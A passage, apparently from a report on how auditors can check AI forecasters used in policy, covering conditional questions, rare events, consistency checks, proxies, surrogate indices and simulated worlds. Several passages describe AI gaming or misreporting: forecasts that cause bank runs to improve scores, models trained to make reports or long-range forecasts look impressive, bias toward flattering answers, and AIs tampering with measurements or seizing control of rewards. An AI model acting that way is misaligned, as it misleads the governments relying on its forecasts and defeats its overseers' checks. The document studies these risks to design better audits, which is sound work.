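| No recession threatens | 10% | 20% |
| All years | 58% | 32% |

The 58% is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10%, because four-fifths of the cuts come when a recession threatens. An AI that forecasts 58% with the cut and 32% without it will be perfectly calibrated on both questions. A member of parliament who takes the difference to be the effect of the cut will conclude that it destroys jobs, when it actually saves them.

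Alexander discusses adding more conditions as a remedy. If the forecaster gives separate figures for years with and without a looming recession, the figures show the true effect. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for an AI. Some companies already distinguish the two kinds of question. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use a separate function when they control the condition, because that is a question about causes. But Alexander knows of no studies of how well adding conditions works. It also fails if the forecaster leaves out a condition that matters, and checking calibration won't expose the omission, as the table shows.

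A government could get better evidence by cutting the payroll tax only in regions chosen at random. Auditors could then score the forecasts for regions with the cut and regions without it. This approach is not practical for a change in interest rates or a treaty, and even for a payroll tax the results would come too late to audit the original decision.

AI may also misunderstand conditional questions. According to Alexander, the models that did worse on these questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's test, in about late 2025, seemed not to have fully understood them. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions, and wouldn't guess whether it was ahead of the average smart person. They expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump.

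*ForecastBench-Sim* (June 2026), a pilot study, uses a simulated world that researchers can run again with one thing changed. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, to suppose that a country had become a republic, its forecasts became much less accurate. When they gave it a condition that changed nothing, its accuracy stayed about the same. The model may have misjudged the effects of the change, since the wording probably wasn't what confused it. But this was a small test of a model that is now old.

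### Rare and distant events

A government might ask whether a banking reform leaves the country with a 1% or a 3% chance of a financial crisis each year. The answer matters, because the second figure means three times as many crises. Suppose the AI says 1%, and an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the error if the truth is 3%, with no more than a 5% chance of rejecting a correct forecast. The standard approximation for the number of cases is

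n = (1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97))² ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 236.

The 1.645 replaces the usual 1.96 because the auditor is checking only whether the forecast risk is too low. The audit would need roughly 240 comparable, independent cases. Among 240 cases, a 1% risk produces two or three crises on average and a 3% risk about seven. With so few crises, the approximation slightly understates the number of cases needed. One country provides one case a year. Combining 24 countries would provide 240 cases in ten years, but they would not be independent, because crises spread across borders.

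Until a disaster happens, a forecaster who ignores the danger can look better than one who recognises it. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives the example of a world with a 2% annual risk of a pandemic or another catastrophe. A forecaster who says 0% every year has a two-in-three chance of still being ahead after 20 years, because 0.98²⁰ is about 0.67. Even after a disaster, the Brier score barely separates the two. Over 50 years with one pandemic, the forecaster who always said 2% averages 0.0196, compared with 0.02 for the one who always said 0%. The logarithmic score would give the 0% forecaster an infinite penalty, but only once the pandemic had begun.

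Forecasters also have little chance to learn from their mistakes about distant events. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose early research found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. It also cites a more encouraging 2023 study, in which experts forecasting slow-moving political trends 25 years ahead achieved a Brier score of 0.07. That score may be less impressive than it looks, since predicting no change often works well for slow-moving trends. The evidence about AI comes mostly from much shorter periods. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far on that test are mainly those with the nearest deadlines.

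A forecaster's skill can also vary from one subject to another. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) found that a language model's accuracy depended heavily on what they asked it and how. An overall score can hide a subject on which the forecaster is consistently wrong.

AI progress seems to be a subject where track records fail. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems before the year ended. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came in September, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November. One such surprise proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated errors in the same direction are harder to explain as bad luck, although Alexander says some experts see no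 problem.

Forecasters may have learned habits on other questions that fail on these. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* suggests that people who forecast the near future learn to expect slower change than other people do, which works well until something changes quickly. A good general record may also help less on unfamiliar subjects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

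Human and AI forecasters both underestimated AI progress, so their agreement would have reassured a minister who compared them. The errors came to light because new AI systems appear every few months. A similar error about the risk of nuclear war could go unnoticed for decades.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasts affect the events they describe. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction. A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people act on it, and a self-defeating one turns out false for the same reason.

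Bank runs are the classic example of a self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this year if its depositors leave their money in, and a 99% chance if they all rush to withdraw it. They will rush if a trusted AI puts the chance of failure above 10%. A published forecast of 2% would be correct because the depositors would stay, and a forecast of 99% would also be correct because they would run. Across 1,000 such banks, about 20 would fail if the AI published 2% for each and about 990 would fail if it published 99%, so the AI would be well calibrated either way.

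The alarming forecaster gets the better Brier score, where lower is better. A perfectly calibrated forecast has an expected score of q(1 − q), where q is the true probability, so the first forecaster's expected score is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 and the second's is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Forecasters normally can't lower this figure, but here the forecast determines q, and a bank in the middle of a run is more predictable than a calm one. A company that trained an AI to improve its score on published forecasts could unintentionally reward it for causing bank runs.

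With a self-defeating forecast, there may be no accurate number to publish. Suppose the chance of an epidemic is 80% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts, and it acts whenever the forecast is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then lowers the true chance to 5%, while any other forecast leaves it at 80%, so no forecast can match the true chance. An accurate figure would exist if the government responded gradually. If every extra percentage point in the forecast led to measures that cut the risk by three-quarters of a point, a forecast of about 46% would be correct, since 80 − 0.75 × 46 is about 46. But a government deciding whether to act needs to know that the risk is 80% if it does nothing, and an auditor who scored that forecast after the government had prevented the epidemic would count it as badly wrong.

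As *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out, a forecast of the chance of an epidemic if the government does nothing can't be resolved once the government acts. An alternative is to keep a random selection of forecasts sealed until the outcomes are known and score only those. Nobody can react to a sealed forecast, so the AI gains nothing by frightening depositors, and a sealed forecast of 80% would get a fair test. However, the government would have to go without some of its warnings, which it might accept for regional job figures but hardly for epidemics. The score would also be weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts are when people do read them.

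*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes changing how developers train the AI. The training would treat each published prediction as an intervention from outside, and would block any signal about the prediction's consequences from flowing back through it into the AI. The AI could still learn that alarming forecasts cause bank runs, but the training would not reward it for causing one. Outsiders would have to inspect the training to confirm that the company had used this method, because the forecasts alone wouldn't show it. Removing the incentive also doesn't settle what the AI should tell the bank's depositors. Forecasts of 2% and 99% would both be accurate, so someone has to choose between them on other grounds, such as the harm a bank failure does.

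## Testing a forecaster against itself

A track record can only be built from forecasts whose outcomes are known. For a distant disaster, the outcome comes too late to be useful, and the effects of a policy can never be observed if parliament rejects it. An auditor can still look for errors by asking a forecaster several related questions and testing whether the answers contradict each other, which researchers call a consistency check.

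Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance that employment will fall next year and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. The correct probabilities must add up to 100%, so at least one of the two answers is wrong by 5 percentage points or more. An auditor can prove this without knowing anything about the labour market. The AI would also lose money if it were willing to bet at its own odds. It would pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if employment falls and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't, so it would spend 1.10 and get back 1 whatever happened. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

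### Proving an error without knowing the answer

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general form of the argument. Let f(x) be the forecaster's answer to question x. The auditor needs a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers, such that whenever P holds among the questions, Q must hold among the correct answers. The forecaster is consistent with the rule if, for all questions,

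P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

In the employment example, P is "the second question is the negation of the first" and Q is "the answers add up to 1". A single case where P holds and Q fails proves that at least one answer is wrong. People only need to be able to check P and Q, not the answers themselves, so the method could work on a forecaster far better than any human.

Fluri and colleagues first tried this kind of test on chess, where programs were already far better than people. Even a grandmaster may not know the chances of winning from a difficult position, but a beginner can see that rotating the board doesn't change them if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In 200,000 random positions of this kind, rotating or reflecting the board changed Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of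 cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, which fell to 0% after Black played the move Leela itself recommended.

Such blunders were rare, and giving Leela enough computing power to search eight times as many positions reduced them by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm designed to look for failures found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling did. An auditor of a superhuman forecaster would probably need a similar algorithm, and therefore permission to ask the forecaster many questions.

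The same team tested forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The probabilities a model gives for a question and its negation should add up to 100%. GPT-4's were off by more than 20 points in 10.9% of pairs, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 improved much less on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. It failed badly in 58.8% of cases, compared with 68.6% for GPT-3.5.

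### A recession and a rise in interest rates

Rules that connect more than two answers can expose less obvious mistakes. Suppose an AI gives a 50% chance of recession if the central bank raises interest rates, a 20% chance if it doesn't, and a 40% chance that it will raise them. These answers commit the AI to an overall chance of recession of

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32.

If it answers 40% when asked directly, at least one of its answers is wrong, and a bettor can again make a certain profit. She sells the AI a recession ticket for 0.40. She then buys two conditional recession tickets from it, one for 0.50 that counts only if rates rise and one for 0.20 that counts only if they don't. The AI refunds whichever ticket doesn't count. If a recession comes, she pays out 1 and collects 1, so only the prices matter. She also spends 0.12 on three-tenths of a ticket that pays 1 if rates rise.

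| | Rates rise | Rates don't rise |
|---|---|---|
| Recession tickets | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.40 − 0.20 = +0.20 |
| Part-ticket on a rate rise | 0.30 − 0.12 = +0.18 | −0.12 |
| Profit | +0.08 | +0.08 |

Her profit is the difference between 0.40 and 0.32. That profit doesn't show which of the four answers is wrong, because the AI could make them consistent by changing any one of them. It could lower the overall chance of recession to 32%, raise the chance of a rate rise to 67%, raise the chance of recession after a rate rise to 70%, or raise the chance of recession without a rate rise to 33%.

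A central bank would care which answer is wrong. In the original answers, recession is 30 points more likely if rates rise. Changing the 50% to 70% would widen that difference to 50 points, while changing the 20% to 33% would narrow it to about 17. The auditor can prove only that at least one of the four answers is wrong by about 3.5 points or more, because smaller errors, even in all four, could not explain the inconsistency.

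### Does consistency go with accuracy?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned guaranteed profits into a score. They used ten rules, including the negation and recession rules above. At fixed prices a bettor could repeat a winning bet forever, so they imagined a market whose prices move as she trades, which limits her profit. If the forecaster gives an event probability p and its negation probability r, the most she can guarantee is

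−2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r)).

Answers of 0.6 and 0.5 score about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues chose for failing a check. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is 0.1 away from 1, but they score 0.057 because the formula weights errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

They then compared these scores with the Brier scores of forecasters built on language models from 2024. The correlation was 0.62 on questions from prediction platforms and 0.49 on questions written from news articles, so the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Scores on a rule about conditional probabilities had the strongest correlations, at 0.92 and 0.71. For the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where the forecasters that followed the rule more closely were, if anything, less accurate.

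Some of this correlation reflects better models doing better at everything. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so consistency was only a slightly better indicator of forecasting skill than the exam.

Unlike an exam, though, consistency checks apply to the forecasts themselves, including those nobody can score yet. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used this set on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training it on the outcomes of past events. Training made the model more consistent overall, reducing the guaranteed profit by 15%, but less consistent on the negation rule, one of the simplest checks, where the profit rose by 46%.

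### Stronger models

Inconsistencies are much harder to find in the best models of 2026. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven of them on the rule from the recession example, using invented puzzles with known answers. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the figures implied by its other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. All seven did well on simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of all the possible causes of a fault added up to 1.

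Large gaps were a useful warning. For every model, direct answers were two to five times as far from the truth when the gap was large as when it was small, though the two most consistent models had only six large gaps in total. The models differed in which answer was usually more accurate when the gap was large. The figure implied by a model's other answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. An auditor could learn which of a forecaster's answers to distrust only from questions with known answers.

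One of Potash's checks caught DeepSeek V4-Pro confusing correlation with causation. In a puzzle about batteries from two production lines, the model had to say how many would keep their capacity if technicians charged all of them slowly. It answered 67.35%, but that was the share among only the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, most of which came from the better line. The model's own answers about each line implied the correct figure, 60.5%. A member of parliament would make the same mistake by treating a forecast of what will happen if a tax cut passes as a measure of the tax cut's effect. The check worked because the puzzle stated that the production line was the only other factor that mattered, and nobody can make that assurance about a tax cut.

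*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures how inconsistent a set of answers is by the profit per unit staked that the bettor can guarantee. To make the answers consistent, at least one must change by that amount, and none needs to change by more. In the employment example, the amount is 5 points. The paper tested 15 models by asking for the chances that a share's return the next day would fall in various ranges, with 14 questions for each share. The models' average inconsistency ranged from 0.2 to 20 points. Their Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by Brier score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by consistency. The most consistent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, and newer models such as Claude Fable 5 were less consistent.

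The measured inconsistency depends heavily on how an auditor asks the questions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one query, its inconsistency almost disappeared. An auditor should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, so that the AI can't adjust one answer to fit another. Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made the answers less consistent. The inconsistency was also more than three times as large for returns two to ten years ahead as for next-day returns, and the researchers could measure it without waiting for any outcomes.

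### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster can pass these checks without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question satisfies seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten rules, and being certain of a single imagined future satisfies all ten. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is sure that every share will rise by exactly 150%.

A more plausible danger is that one false belief distorts many answers. An AI that had accepted the original Potsdam forecast could give consistent answers about incomes, tax revenues and poverty that were all distorted by the faulty Uzbek data, and checking them against one another would not reveal the error.

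Correcting inconsistent answers therefore improves accuracy only slightly. The simplest correction to 60% and 50% is to take 5 points off each, which gives 55% and 45%. This lowers the sum of the two squared errors by 0.005 whether or not employment falls, from 0.41 to 0.405 if it does and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, which tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 on ForecastBench questions. When they adjusted its forecasts just enough to remove every inconsistency they tested for, its Brier score improved by only 2.8%. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile the answers itself also removed the inconsistencies, but made the Brier score 4.0% worse.

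They had more success training a small model to read the reasons behind the conflicting forecasts. The model removed more than 80% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. A version trained without any reward for consistency left much more of the inconsistency in place, but improved the Brier score by 9.7%, a statistically indistinguishable amount. The gain in accuracy seems to have come from reading the reasons and from training on outcomes.

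Developers may soon routinely train models for consistency. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they should, as long as they also train for correct answers so that a model can't succeed by giving trivial ones. Consistency training could make models more useful, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports that training small models against a betting penalty also improved their factual accuracy.

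A pass means less to an auditor, though, once the company has trained its model on the check. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to satisfy particular rules and found no reliable improvement on other rules or in Brier scores. In earlier work by Fluri and colleagues, instructing GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation cut bad failures on negation from 10.9% to 2.9%, but bad failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. An auditor should therefore keep inventing new rules rather than rely on a published list.

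Some apparent violations are not errors. Two questions about a recession may look equivalent but use different official definitions. Forecasts that change the outcome cause a deeper problem, which Fluri and colleagues acknowledge their method doesn't handle. An AI asked in two ways whether there will be a run on a bank could answer 2% and 99%, and either figure would be correct if it were the one published, because depositors would react to it.

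### The comparison with accounting identities

Economists have long checked models in a similar way. By definition, GDP equals consumption plus investment plus government spending plus exports minus imports. If a finance ministry forecasts a GDP of 1,000 billion and its forecasts of the parts add up to 980 billion, an outsider can prove that at least one of the forecasts is wrong without knowing anything about next year's economy.

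Passing is equally weak evidence in both cases. A modeller can make the total right by calculating investment as the remainder, which moves every other error into the investment figure. An identity also holds however people behave, so it can't show whether a payroll tax cut will create 40,000 jobs or 120,000. *Investor's Last Exam* (2026), a test of AI systems on investment analysis, includes a forecasting task about Tesla. Three systems earned full marks for their supporting analysis, and their sales and revenue figures were perfectly consistent with each other, but their forecasts of deliveries, revenue and profit margin were all wrong.

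The two models differ once a check fails. In the ministry's model, an outsider can trace the missing 20 billion through the equations to the line with the error. Nobody can trace the gap between 40% and 32% through a language model's weights in the same way. The auditor can tell the central bank not to rely on the four answers as a set, but can't tell it which one to change.

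## Checking a forecast through proxies

A forecaster's answers can agree with one another and still be wrong, so an auditor also needs outside evidence. When the outcome is years away, the auditor may have to use a proxy, something measurable now that usually goes with accuracy. Medical researchers often judge cancer drugs by whether tumours shrink, because survival takes years to measure. An auditor could similarly judge an AI's forecast for 2040 by how well the same AI predicts next month's events.

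Proxy verification depends on three claims: the auditor can measure the proxy now, the proxy was correlated with accuracy in past cases, and that correlation still holds for this forecaster and this question. An auditor can check the first two with measurements and old data. The third is much harder to check, because the only direct test is the outcome that the proxy stands in for.

The link between a proxy and accuracy is especially doubtful if the company has trained its AI on the proxy. Suppose auditors grade the written reports behind employment forecasts, and half of past reports looked thorough. Of the forecasts with thorough-looking reports, 80% came within 1% of the outcome, compared with 40% of the others, so the overall figure was 60%. A company then trains its AI to write reports that look thorough, without improving its forecasts. Every report now looks thorough, so the auditors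 expect 80% of the forecasts to be that close, but only 60% are. Selecting an AI by its grades can also weaken the link, though less severely. A company that tries 200 versions of its AI and submits the one with the best grades is choosing partly for accuracy and partly for anything else the graders like.

### The surrogate index

Economists have worked out what a proxy needs to succeed. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for estimating a policy's long-term effect from its short-term effects, using two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who received the policy and everyone's early outcomes. The second follows different people for longer and records both early and late outcomes, but it need not record who received the policy. Researchers use the second dataset to work out how early outcomes predict the late one. They then apply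 that formula to everyone in the experiment and compare the average prediction for people with and without the policy.

Suppose the finance ministry cuts payroll tax in randomly chosen regions. After a year, those regions have had 5 more hires and 2 fewer layoffs per 1,000 workers than the rest. In older records, each extra hire goes with 0.4 extra jobs five years later, and each avoided layoff with 0.7. The estimated five-year effect is

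5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.7 = 3.4 jobs per 1,000 workers,

or 34,000 jobs in a workforce of ten million.

The method needs three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** people with and without the policy don't differ in other ways that matter, once researchers allow for their recorded backgrounds. Random assignment takes care of this.
- **Surrogacy:** among people in the experiment with the same early outcomes and background, those who received the policy do no better or worse later than those who didn't.
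- **Comparability:** people with the same early outcomes and background have the same later prospects in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues prove that nobody can test these assumptions with the two datasets alone, because the experiment doesn't include the late outcome and the longer data don't include the policy. In their example, a researcher judges online advertisements by clicks. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were probably more likely to buy. But a clickbait advertisement would attract clicks without interesting anyone in the product, so the researcher would wrongly predict more sales.

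Surrogacy can also fail when a hidden cause affects both the proxy and the outcome. For example, motivated people may find work quickly and also be better at keeping it. If a programme pushes less motivated people into early jobs, their later employment will probably rise by less than past data would suggest. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes another method for such cases.

### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

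Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on GAIN, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In a randomised trial that began in the late 1980s, 4,405 people in Riverside were in the programme and 1,040 were not. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set the later Riverside data aside and tried to estimate that effect from the first few quarters. They used data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early outcomes predict later employment.

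| Quarters of Riverside data | Estimate if the early effect simply continued | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With six quarters of data, the index came very close to the nine-year result, while the simple estimate was nearly double that result. But the researchers knew six quarters were enough only because they already had the nine-year result. Someone working in real time might have stopped at three quarters and reported 4.2.

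The full data also let the researchers test the assumptions. With six quarters of data, surrogacy passed, since being in the programme made almost no further difference to later employment. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early records, a statistically significant gap. The estimate may have been accurate anyway because a gap that is the same for people with and without the programme cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. A gap in another city might not cancel out. Without assuming surrogacy, the six quarters of data are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points, so they can't show whether the programme helped.

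Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several trials. Such a library would help with another job-training programme, but less with a policy that has no close precedent.

The method has a mixed record elsewhere. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested it on nine trials in development economics, which ranged from cash grants to deworming and followed people for 5 to 20 years. It underestimated positive effects by a small amount, 0.05 standard deviations on average. They think this is partly because the trials did not measure every route by which a policy works. They found no sign that the bias was smaller where early outcomes predicted late ones more accurately, so a strong past correlation, the usual argument for a proxy, did not ensure that the proxy would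 measure a policy's effect correctly.

Businesses face a similar problem when they choose which customers to target. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index gave almost the same estimates as actual revenue over 18 months. But choosing a policy to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice.

### The heart drugs that improved the proxy

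Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Researchers took patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. According to NEJM Journal Watch's summary of the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

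The old data correctly showed that extra heartbeats go with sudden death. But the drugs also affected the heart in ways that the count of extra beats did not capture, which is called a failure of surrogacy. An auditor who checked only the heart tracings would have approved the drugs. Doctors also had a plausible theory of why suppressing extra beats should help, but the theory was not enough to protect their patients.

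Evidence against a proxy may not transfer to new cases either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the CAST result too broadly, to patients with heart conditions the trial had not studied. An auditor could make the same mistake by rejecting a proxy for every forecaster because it had failed for one.

### Does short-run skill predict long-run skill?

For an AI forecaster, the obvious proxy is accuracy on questions that resolve soon. There is little evidence about how well this proxy works, even for human forecasters. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that studied long-range forecasting, points out that many old forecasts are too vague to score. Others are precise but can't be checked, for instance because nobody kept measuring the quantity they predicted.

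In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. The researchers argue that predictability usually declines with time, but at different rates for different subjects. An auditor therefore can't estimate an AI's accuracy at ten years by reducing its one-month accuracy by a standard amount.

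An AI model that forecasts better than another at a short horizon can forecast worse at a longer one. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested 28 language models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The models read a report on a game at turn 60 and gave a range of likely values for quantities later in the game, such as the gold in a civilisation's treasury. For turn 90, the correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy was +0.67. For turn 270, it was −0.42, so the more capable models tended to do worse. The pattern was similar for American measles cases from 1928 to 1962, where the correlation fell from +0.64 two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks.

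More capable models seem better at spotting rapid growth, but they also extend it too far. When an epidemic peaks or a civilisation loses a war, the top of their forecast range is much too high. In one test on Brazilian inflation in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, then gave a central forecast about seven million times too high.

A Brier score on yes-or-no questions can miss this failure entirely. Suppose two models are asked whether a treasury will exceed 500 gold, both give a 40% probability, and it ends with 300. They get the same score, even if one put its upper limit at 600 and the other at 50,000. The more capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions about the Freeciv games, with a correlation of +0.45.

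The researchers compared accuracy with general capability, not with accuracy at other horizons, so these results don't show that short-run accuracy is a bad sign. The problem was also specific to explosive growth. On synthetic data that grew steadily before a crash, the more capable models did better. Among the models with enough usable answers, telling them that the measles figures described a communicable disease weakened the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08, and a forecasting system that searches the news would have far more context than that. Still, an auditor who had seen only the first few weeks of results could easily have recommended the wrong model.

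### Recursive forecasting

An AI may also do badly on distant questions because of how its developer trained it. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, April 2026), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagines a model called Requiem that forecasts very well up to a month ahead. Its developer could reward accuracy only on questions that resolved within about a month, so it graded longer-range forecasts immediately, by how good they looked. When someone asks Requiem in August 2032 about the November presidential election, it gives a polished answer that events soon contradict. Requiem could have made a better forecast, but it had been trained to make its long-range forecasts impressive.

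Arun proposes replacing the three-month forecast with a chain of one-month forecasts:

1. On 7 August, the developer asks what the model will say on 7 September about its own forecast of 7 October.
2. On 7 September, the developer asks what the model will forecast on 7 October.
3. On 7 October, the developer asks who will win.
4. On 7 November, the election decides.

The developer scores the August and September answers against the next month's answer, and only the October answer against the result. Suppose the model puts a candidate's chance of winning at 55% in August, 60% in September and 70% in October, and the candidate wins. Under the Brier score, the penalties are 0.0025 for August, 0.01 for September and 0.09 for October.

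Working backward from the last forecast shows why this should encourage honesty. In October, the model does best by giving its most accurate estimate of the probability. In September, it does best by predicting that October estimate, and in August by predicting the September one. So even a model that cares only about next month's reward has a reason to forecast November accurately. The scheme resembles temporal difference learning, an established training method that uses later estimates as targets for earlier ones, but Arun's main aim is to draw out skill the model already has.

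A bias in every answer accumulates along the chain, whereas a mistake in only the October forecast is added once. Arun considers a model that gives up some reward to produce a favoured answer, such as an optimistic one. Under the Brier score, the distortion grows by a fixed amount per step. Under the logarithmic score, it grows exponentially, with each step multiplying the odds by a roughly constant factor. Suppose the true chance is 10% and the bias adds about 2 percentage points at the last forecast before the outcome. In a chain of twelve forecasts, the earliest would be about 34% under the Brier score and about 50% under the logarithmic score. Further training should reduce the bias, because each biased answer differs from the next one by an amount the developer can penalise.

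Arun lists several conditions for the scheme to work. The final score has to be reliable, so the scheme fails if an AI can tamper with the measurement, or if the model expects other AIs to have seized control of its rewards by the time it is scored. The forecast must not change the outcome much. Developers must not train another AI to obtain favourable forecasts, since that AI might learn to manipulate the measurements. The model also has to believe that the developer will do the scoring. Even if these conditions hold, the scheme would not help with a model that prioritises flattering its users over getting reward. Arun presents the scheme as a proposal and reports no experiments.

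For an auditor, the larger difficulty is timing. There are no scores in August and only one in September, which compares two of the AI's own forecasts. Forecasts of 55% and 60% agree fairly well even if both rest on the same mistake about the voters. The chain gives the AI a useful incentive to be accurate, but nobody can check the forecast against the actual result until November. If the question is about the effects of a tax cut and parliament rejects the cut, there will be no result to score the forecast against.

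### Replaying a simulated world

Freeciv is also the simulated world behind *ForecastBench-Sim*, the pilot study of conditional forecasts. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play on from both versions, which shows the true effect of the change. They can also replay the same position many times with different random numbers and count how often an event happens. That frequency would be very close to the true probability, so auditors could score forecasts against it, as the study suggests.

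Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, used 475 Freeciv worlds to test eleven language models. They edited saved games, for example by adding to a treasury or founding a city, and compared the results with unedited copies. They scored the predicted size of the effects as

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) ÷ (total size of the actual effects).

A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one that always predicts no effect gets 0. If an edit makes a treasury 100 gold larger and the model predicts an increase of 250, the score is 1 − 150/100 = −0.5. In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero and nine scored below −0.3. The best, Claude Opus 5, got −0.08. Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but they also changed their forecasts about as much after placebo edits, which should have made almost no difference, as after real ones. The game's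 randomness doesn't explain the poor scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own and +0.13 with tools and a manual of the game's rules and patterns.

Li and colleagues conclude that skill at ordinary forecasting doesn't reliably carry over to predicting the effects of a change. Their figures suggest that it carries over in part. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.75, so ordinary forecasting scores were a fair guide to which models predicted effects better. But a high score didn't reliably show that a model predicted effects well enough. GLM-5.3, the best at forecasting quantities, came second on the size of effects but would have done better by predicting that nothing would change.

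It is unclear how far results from a game apply to real policy. Li and colleagues report correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 between their overall score and three real-world forecasting leaderboards, but each comparison covers only four to six models. With four models, even a correlation of 0.94 would not be statistically significant, although their test on the combined data was significant. ForecastBench-Sim covers 30 models, and its scores correlate more weakly with real-world scores, at 0.43. Its scores also have a correlation of 0.48 with a general capability index, so better models may simply do better at everything.

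These comparisons all concern ordinary forecasts, so they don't show that a model that correctly predicts the effect of 500 gold in Freeciv will correctly predict the effect of a payroll tax cut. Alexander argues, reasonably, that the game can still provide preliminary data, because the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in the game and the real world, even though the real world is harder to forecast. However, Freeciv's civilisations follow programmed rules, while employers can respond to a tax in ways nobody has written down. An AI that fails in the game might also still forecast the tax cut correctly, since it has probably read far more about payroll taxes than about a modified strategy game.

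Training could weaken the proxy further. Li and colleagues recommend using tests like theirs to train better models, but a company could then raise its score simply by teaching its AI about Freeciv.

### Interactive proofs for learned models

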